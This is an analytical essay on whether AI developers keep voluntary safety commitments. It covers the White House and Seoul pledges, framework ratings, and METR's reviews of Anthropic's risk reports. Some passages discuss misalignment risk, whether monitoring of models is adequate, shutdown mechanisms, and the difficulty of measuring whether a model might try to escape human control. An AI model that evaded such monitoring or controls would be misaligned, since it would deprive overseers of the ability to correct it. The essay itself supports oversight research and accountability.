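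A firmer rule would apply a loosened safeguard only to models that a developer starts training after it publishes the change. The developer could still correct a mistaken promise, but it couldn't use the correction to release a nearly finished model. Anthropic would then have had to protect Claude Opus 4 under the old wording on insiders, or explain publicly why it hadn't.

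## Which parts of the White House and Seoul AI commitments were kept?

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, but governments have also persuaded many of them to sign two shared sets of commitments, at the White House in 2023 and at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Both sets mix precise promises with vague ones, so we can compare how the same companies treated each kind.

### Eight promises to the White House

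Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight others joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments, and only the one on public reporting requires them to tell the public what they have done.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the sixteen signatories had done by the end of 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. A company got a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the phrase required.

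| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts search models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
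| Provenance | Help people recognise AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and test results | 64% |
| Societal risks | Support safety research, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems like cancer, and teach people about AI | 35% |

The average company scored about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

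The 92% score for provenance is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they passed automatically. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the highest score for any commitment. But six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the industry group whose labelling standard many of them use, so they had promised something they were already helping to build.

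On weight security, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google passed one, and the other eleven companies passed none. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%. The paper's results section also gives an average of 22.9%, which doesn't fit these scores.

Companies' scores varied widely, although all had signed essentially the same text. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Forum membership also counted as evidence of sharing information, which earned some companies points, but this affected only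 two of the 30 indicators.

### Did the specific promises score higher?

At first glance, companies kept the precise promise on information sharing better than the vague one. They promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing safety standards, and all sixteen did so by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. They also promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", but only two of the sixteen, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they gave the government information that wasn't public. Both had agreements that let the institute test their models.

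But joining a consortium is much easier than letting a government examine a new model. It is also easier to verify, because a consortium can publish its list of members, while outsiders can't see exchanges of confidential information. The promise that scored 100% was more precise, less stringent and more verifiable than the one that scored 12.5%, so we can't tell from their scores which of these differences mattered.

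The table below groups the indicators by how specific they are. It uses the company scores in the full version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, counts Palantir as one of the eleven zeros on weight security, and leaves out provenance because of the automatic passes. The grouping is only an illustration, since Wang and colleagues didn't sort the indicators this way and another reader might sort some of them differently.

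| Kind of promise | Example | Indicators | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish specific information | Report a model's limitations | 7 | 64% |
| Take another definite step | Let only staff who need the weights have access to them | 8 | 38% |
| Pursue an open-ended aim | Advance privacy | 11 | 42% |

The 15 specific promises score 50%, eight points more than the open-ended ones, but the whole advantage comes from the promises to publish. The other specific promises score slightly lower than the open-ended ones, and would score 29% without the consortium that everyone joined. Two indicators, on internal and external red-teaming, could count as open-ended. Moving them changes the last two figures in the table only slightly, to 34% and 43%.

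The seven promises to publish are the best evidence in the data, because they are about equally specific and a company can't keep them in secret. Even so, they had very different results:

| What companies promised to report | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Effects on societal risks, such as bias | 7 |
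| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

The first four are roughly what a company would tell its customers anyway. Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities. Companies passed 86% of the time on these four and 35% on the other three, which required them to run tests that might turn out badly and publish the results. Companies had to report dangerous capabilities only to the extent that it was "responsible" to do so, which may explain some of the low score for safety evaluations. Still, compliance seems to have depended far more on how much a promise required than on how precisely the White House worded it.

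The red-teaming commitment shows how extra detail can make a promise harder to keep. Seven companies passed on internal testing and eight on testing by outsiders. The White House also listed risks that deserved "significant attention", such as weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and models that control physical equipment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered the list. Amazon described repeated testing for security, privacy and fairness but did not get credit because it gave no evidence of testing for self-copying or tool use. Amazon would probably have passed if the commitment had only required companies to "test for serious risks".

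### Protecting children and empowering safety teams

The loosest promises are in the commitment on societal risks, where companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. The text doesn't specify how much protection is enough. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Eleven of the sixteen companies passed.

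Only Google and Inflection met the commitment to empower trust and safety teams, although that commitment is just as vague. To meet it, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection built safety assessments into their launch process and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team and some of its work, but gave no clear evidence that the team had any power.

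Different tests could easily have reversed these results. A scorer who gave credit just for having a safety team would have passed more companies, and one who asked whether Meta's platforms were safe for children might have failed Meta. So the scores for vague promises depend on both what companies did and the test the scorers chose.

The scorers didn't always agree on that test. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and gave the same score in 363 cases, or 75.6%. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues settled the remaining cases by discussion. They name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with differences in how much detail companies published. Researchers who judged testable election pledges agreed 93% of the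 time, though they worked from a shared file of evidence.

Even the scope of the promises was open to dispute. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the best ones then available, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. Wang and colleagues sensibly scored each company's leading model at the end of 2024, but a company whose models never reached the 2023 frontier could claim that it had almost no obligations under the July text.

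### What a zero means

A zero on an indicator means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. They acknowledge that a company may have kept its promise without publishing any. Anthropic, for example, got no point for limiting access to model weights, because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. Amazon got no point for detecting insider threats because it had published nothing specific to its Nova models, though a company that runs so much of the world's cloud computing probably has a programme for detecting them.

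Companies also have a good reason to say little about security, since a detailed description of how they protect a model could help someone steal it. The 17% for weight security may therefore reflect poor security, sensible secrecy or, most likely, both.

For the seven promises to publish, failing to publish is itself a breach, so 64% is a fair estimate of the true compliance rate. For the 19 other indicators in the regrouped table, companies showed that they had kept their promises in 40% of cases, and we don't know whether they did in the other 60%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 38% to 100% for the specific steps and from about 42% to 100% for the open-ended aims, so the four-point difference between the lower figures doesn't show which were kept more often. Wang and colleagues also relied on companies' own statements, so some promises counted as kept could have been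 broken.

Asking the companies directly helps only a little. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and rewarding outside reports, which broadly matches their own scores. But her evidence also came mostly from the companies.

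The scores also have no baseline from before July 2023, so a company that already had outside testers and kept them scores the same as one that hired its first testers because of the commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report within six months, partly to show what they changed. They also want commitments to state a specific goal and what would count as evidence of reaching it. Their scores support this advice as a way to make promises easier to judge, but can't show that companies would keep more of them.

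### The Seoul deadline

One of the Seoul commitments of May 2024 is much easier to check. Sixteen companies agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that did.

| Result | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Published by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
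| Published a draft by the deadline and finished it later | xAI |
| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing of the kind | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nine of the sixteen original signatories published frameworks on time, or ten if xAI's draft counts. IBM summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. Four more companies signed later. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, published frameworks, and 01.AI and Minimax did not. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, but none of the original signatories that missed the deadline altogether had done so. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight without one.

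The deadline probably had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, but seven of the other thirteen companies published something by the deadline, several of them in the last few days. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of all such frameworks in 2025. Without the deadline, some might have published later or not at all. It is harder to say what would have happened if they had promised to publish a framework "in due course", because the summit would still have given them an occasion to announce it.

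The result also depends on what counts as a framework. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors technology companies, reported that ten of the sixteen companies had left at least one part of the promise unfulfilled, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. It gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The compliance rate is therefore about 60% if any framework counts and 38% if it must include everything specified in the Seoul text. That text set an exact date but left more room for judgement about what a framework should contain. The Midas Project complained that even the better frameworks had vague risk thresholds.

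Later publications will be harder to credit to Seoul, because the companies may simply be obeying California's law.

### "As appropriate" and "not at all"

Other parts of the Seoul text are much looser. In AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to "continually invest" in managing risks. A company can hardly break these promises, and nobody seems to have calculated a compliance rate for them.

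In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Their strongest promise, which has no date or vague qualifier, was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't reduce its risks below those thresholds.

This promise is strict, but each company decides when it applies, because the company sets the threshold, chooses the tests, and assesses whether its safeguards are good enough. No signatory appears to have announced that one of its models posed an intolerable risk that it couldn't reduce. The promise has therefore probably never applied in a way that outsiders could see, so it shouldn't be counted as kept.

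Outsiders can check whether companies wrote the promise into their frameworks. According to METR's December 2025 record of these frameworks, ten of the original sixteen signatories had one, and eight of the ten named levels of dangerous capability. Only six had conditions for halting both the release of a model and its development: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other ten signatories had promised in Seoul to stop in extreme cases but had no published rule for doing so.

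Some frameworks also included conditions that are not in the Seoul sentence. In its framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote in its framework in early 2025 that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that four of the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so "weakened" may be a harsh reading in some cases. But in its 2026 policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause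 if its competitors are careless, which is hard to reconcile with the unconditional sentence it signed in Seoul.

Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets companies' approaches "evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly. It is unclear whether that permission covers the promise to stop or only the methods for keeping it. A company could therefore cite this sentence, one of the loosest in the text, to get out of the promise to stop, which is the strongest.

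### Was Gemini 2.5 Pro "deployed" in March?

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that people can agree on what a company did and still disagree about whether it kept its promise. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. About three weeks later, it published a short model card that included a summary of its safety testing. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

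Critics argue that Google had deployed the model by March, whatever label it used, because ordinary people could use it then. The Seoul text requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be transparent about how they carry out their commitments. If the public sees the results only after release, it can't tell whether the tests came first or object to a release that is going badly.

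But the text doesn't define "deploy" or say when a company must publish its results. It also lets a company withhold information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets, if the harm would be out of proportion to the public benefit. Because there was no deadline, Google could have run every test before 25 March and described them in April without breaching the text. The delay was still bad for transparency and hard to defend given the spirit of the commitment.

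One more sentence could have prevented most of this argument. If companies had promised to publish their safety results by the day any member of the public could use a model, Google's actual publication date would clearly have missed the deadline. But with that deadline in place, Google might have published on time or refused to sign.

### Two promises from late 2026

On 9 November 2026, several governments and AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each.

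In the Paris Call, developers promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that does no outside testing can say that none was appropriate, and one that does some can carry on as before, since its support only has to be consistent with what it already does.

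Other clauses are firmer. Developers commit to disclosing their models' known risks and to having mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise isn't qualified by "where appropriate", but it has no deadline and no test of whether the mechanism works. Outsiders would probably learn that a company had broken it only after a shutdown failed. The Paris Call mentions the Seoul commitments as groundwork but, unlike them, sets no deadline and includes no promise to hold back a model altogether. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak.

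Less than a month later, two of the signatories made a much more exact promise. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind without these weaknesses, in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They had previously expected the move to take several years.

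Three days earlier, both companies had joined Amazon, Apple, Google and others in a vaguer statement on the same subject. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the eight companies supported the US government's call for organisations to switch "as soon as possible". They said they were working to help others do so, but set no date for their own systems.

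The December 5 pledge names two companies, an action and a deadline, so people will be able to check on 1 July 2027 whether it was met. The Paris Call's promise on testing sets no date for such a check. But if Anthropic and OpenAI do finish on time, the pledge's exact wording may have little to do with it, because both companies need to protect their models and their customers' data, and they know better than almost anyone how serious the weaknesses are. Outside testing, by contrast, mostly protects other people and can delay a launch.

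The pledge also doesn't specify which systems are critical, or whether a company has finished if one old database still uses the previous methods. Anyone can connect to the companies' public servers and see which kind of encryption they offer, but only the companies can see the rest, and the statement names no outside auditor.

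## What can a bindingness score tell us about an AI safety framework?

A safety framework can contain dozens of promises, and many of them won't apply until models become more dangerous. Ratings of frameworks are therefore mostly based on the text. These ratings could still help predict what a developer will do, depending on what the raters counted.

### What the ratings count

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI rate each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. A bare mention of a practice earns 10%, partial coverage 25%, and substantial detail 75%. They then weight the marks and average them over four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

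The total score can hide a low score in the area a reader cares about most. Anthropic scored 34% overall, in large part because of its scores for governance (49%) and risk treatment (41%). In risk analysis, which covers the thresholds that trigger action, it scored 21%, the same as xAI and less than OpenAI (28%) or Meta (27%). The 21% is a better guide than the total to how exactly Anthropic has said when it will act.

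The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) averages the grades of seven reviewers, who each decide how much weight to give the evidence. The grades reflect more than a framework's text. Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, got a D- for safety frameworks without having published one, and the institute says the company's grade largely reflects Chinese regulation. The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker is narrower and covers whether companies published the kind of framework they had promised at the Seoul summit.

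Raters can disagree even about which company ranks higher. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while an earlier rating by AI Lab Watch, which also covered other safety practices, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Raters can also have a conflict of interest. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which it then ranked third of twelve.

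Nobody appears to have checked any of these ratings against what the companies did afterwards. The closest substitute is the institute's separate grade for risk assessment, which covers the testing that companies have carried out, not what they say they will do. Five companies appear in both sets of ratings:

| Company | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety framework (Future of Life Institute) | Risk assessment in practice (Future of Life Institute) |
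|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- |

Companies with higher text scores generally got better grades for testing, though Google did as well as Anthropic with a much lower text score. Five companies are too few to support a general claim, and the same reviewers gave both of the institute's grades. Also, the last column measures how good the testing was, not whether each company did what its framework required.

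Company size and resources could explain much of the pattern, since a company with a large safety team can write a longer framework and run more tests. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum take six of the top seven places in SaferAI's ranking, and they did much better than other companies on the White House commitments. If resources do explain the pattern, a high score might predict good conduct but add little to what a forecaster could guess from the company's name.

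### What a high score does and doesn't imply

xAI published a draft of its framework with specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI published the final framework the following month without those thresholds.

This wasn't strictly a breach, because the thresholds were only in a draft. But outsiders could compare the model with the thresholds and see that xAI later removed them. If the draft had promised only to keep the risk of cyberattacks "acceptable", there would have been no threshold to remove. So a high score for exact wording means outsiders will find it easier to name a breach, and the company will find it harder to back away from a commitment unnoticed. The company's own staff are also less likely to make an honest mistake about what the commitment requires.

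Stelling and colleagues give marks for describing a process, whether or not the process is good, so a high score doesn't show that a promise is demanding. They point out that a company could set a clear threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or promise outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence.

A bindingness score also doesn't show that a promise will last until it is needed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came top in SaferAI's ratings. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026, after the assessment period closed, and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anyone who used its 34% score to forecast Anthropic's behaviour that summer was relying on a text that no longer applied.

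Whether the developer will comply is a separate question. The institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", and it found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave public reassurances that didn't match their commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

### Reading two clauses closely

A forecaster can learn more from a single clause than from a total score. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the company's August 2026 risk report compared the speed-up with a factor of two. Amazon's framework, as METR recorded it in December 2025, has a vaguer clause, which says that when tests "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards".

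| | Anthropic's research threshold | Amazon's safeguards clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI speeds up research by a factor of two | Tests demonstrate a critical capability, such as guiding people who want to make weapons |
| Action | Discuss the risk in a public report; no automatic pause | Apply "appropriate" safeguards |
| Date | Each report covers models up to a stated date | None in the clause |
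| Observer | Anthropic's staff, and METR when given access | Amazon's staff |
| Power to amend | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Past record | Anthropic updated the threshold after its previous risk report | Amazon published its framework by the Seoul deadline, which says little about this clause |

The Amazon clause lets Amazon decide what is appropriate, and its use of the word "demonstrate" means that an unclear test result doesn't trigger anything. A scorer who looked mainly at verbs might still rate the clause highly, because it says "will" instead of "may". It also names the team responsible. The clause isn't Amazon's only safeguard, since METR lists Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting a release.

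Anthropic's trigger is much more exact, and people still disagreed about whether its models had reached it. The public report said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

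Even the most precise wording can't help us reliably tell a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2 if nobody can measure the speed-up that precisely. METR later studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about as well, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

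The cause of the speed-up also matters. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for 80% of the increase by October 2026. If the overall pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. A reader who counted every cause, including new staff, would then put Anthropic at the threshold, while one who counted only AI would put it below.

Anthropic could reduce this doubt by promising to treat the threshold as crossed whenever the plausible range includes two. The sentence in its private report would then have been enough to trigger the clause. Amazon's "demonstrate" instead gives the company the benefit of the doubt. A scorer could usefully record which way each clause resolves uncertainty, since people will argue about the borderline results.

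### What METR learned from access

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with different amounts of access, which helps to show what a public text leaves out.

| Review | What METR could use | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research | The report and some non-public material | Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested |
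| November 2026, on automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by July |

In the May review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. It did not rely on the evidence in Anthropic's report, because the staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse. Someone checking only whether Anthropic had published a risk report would have recorded a kept promise and missed these problems with the evidence.

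The October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

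This finding matters to anyone who scores frameworks because a company can earn high marks for promising monitoring in exact terms even if the low risk depends mainly on the models' limits. In that case, the risk may not stay low as the models improve. The reviewers based their lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, so a reader of the public documents couldn't have reached it from the same evidence.

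The October review was "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. For the November review, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data on their progress, and interviews with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low. The risk report covered Anthropic's models up to July 15, and the review appeared nearly four months later, on November 5. If crossing the threshold had required a pause, that would have been late to learn that Anthropic had crossed it.

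METR can see safety information that the public can't. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started to give a METR team "employee-like access", because some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where the important redactions were and what kind of evidence they covered, but readers have to trust its judgement about the rest.

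Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of independent authority seems the most serious problem, because Anthropic could end the arrangement when it most needs scrutiny. Still, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on whether the company's models were clearly below the threshold, which outsiders could not have done just by reading the policy.

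### When the law enforces the text

Under Senate Bill 53, California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. The developer must describe how it approaches the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, but the passage METR quotes doesn't specify how exact the thresholds have to be. A developer that writes "we will test for 14 days" therefore takes on a legal risk it could avoid by writing "we will test thoroughly".

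The size of that risk is uncertain. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $40 million by skipping the 14 days of testing and launching early. The maximum fine is $1 million if this counts as one violation, or $14 million if each skipped day counts separately. Either fine is less than the gain, so the law would have to deter the developer mainly through bad publicity or the developer's reluctance to be seen breaking it.

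The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more exact text. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so a developer can't keep using a list of thresholds that its models passed long ago.

American deception law applies to safety claims more generally. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers, is examining what AI companies have said about safety. Exact claims are easier to disprove, which gives companies a reason to make them true but also to make fewer of them.

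Some evidence from 2026 points to both longer frameworks and weaker legal texts. As American and European deadlines approached, five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index published or updated fuller frameworks. But the institute found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Exact wording on these points would have restricted the companies most.

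Anthropic's separate document for its legal duties is the best example of the opposite tendency. Stelling and colleagues chose to score the company's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, went further, saying that the legal document contains no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. California's law requires developers to describe their approach to internal use, which a company can do without promising much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both the legal document and the 2026 policy rewrite as necessary for flexibility. Neither Calvin's criticism nor Amodei's defense shows that fear of fines caused the weaker wording, though a company that wants flexibility has an obvious reason to leave binding promises out of a document that a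 state can enforce.

Nobody seems to have published evidence that companies keep their precisely worded promises better now that laws apply to them. To find out, researchers would need to know how well companies kept the same promises before the laws applied.

### How to test the scores

A good test would fix the scores before anyone knows the outcomes. SaferAI has already done part of this work by publishing a mark, the relevant quotations and its reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Researchers could divide the quoted passages into individual promises and remove the companies' names. Two people would then independently score each promise for precision, stringency and verifiability.

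The researchers would also save every version of every framework, including drafts, so that deletions like xAI's stay in the data. After two years they would give each original promise one of five results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kept | The promise came due, and the developer did what the original text required |
| Broken | The promise came due, and the developer didn't do it |
| Amended | The developer changed or withdrew the promise before it came due |
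| Untriggered | The condition never occurred |
| Unknown | Nobody outside can tell whether the condition occurred or what the developer did |

Researchers would record Anthropic's research threshold as "unknown" for July 2026, because METR thought it plausible but not certain that the models had crossed it. For an amended promise, they would also record whether the developer kept the original version.

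A useful bindingness score has to improve on simpler forecasts. One common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which takes the difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for kept, 0 for broken), squares it, and averages the squares over all the promises. Lower is better. Suppose developers keep 70% of the promises that come due. A forecaster who says 70% every time gets a Brier score of 0.21. Then suppose a bindingness score divides the promises into two equal groups, and developers keep 80% of the high-scoring ones and 60% of the low-scoring ones. A forecaster who says 80% for the first group and 60% for the second gets 0.20, only slightly better. So a bindingness score could identify a real 20-point difference between groups and still be little help in predicting whether a developer will keep a particular promise.

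The study should also compare high- and low-scoring promises by the same company, to check that the score doesn't just reflect which company wrote the text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60% of promises kept, researchers would need about 80 promises in each group that had been judged kept or broken. If only 40% of promises can be judged, they would need to start with about 400, or 33 from each of the twelve frameworks. The real number would be higher, because promises by the same company tend to be kept or broken together.

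Many results would probably be unknown. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people are talking about verifying AI companies' commitments before the companies have made structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Embedded evaluators such as METR could investigate a random sample of the unknown cases. For this to work, the researchers would have to choose the sample, and the companies would have to agree in advance to let the evaluators publish each verdict, even if the evidence stayed secret.
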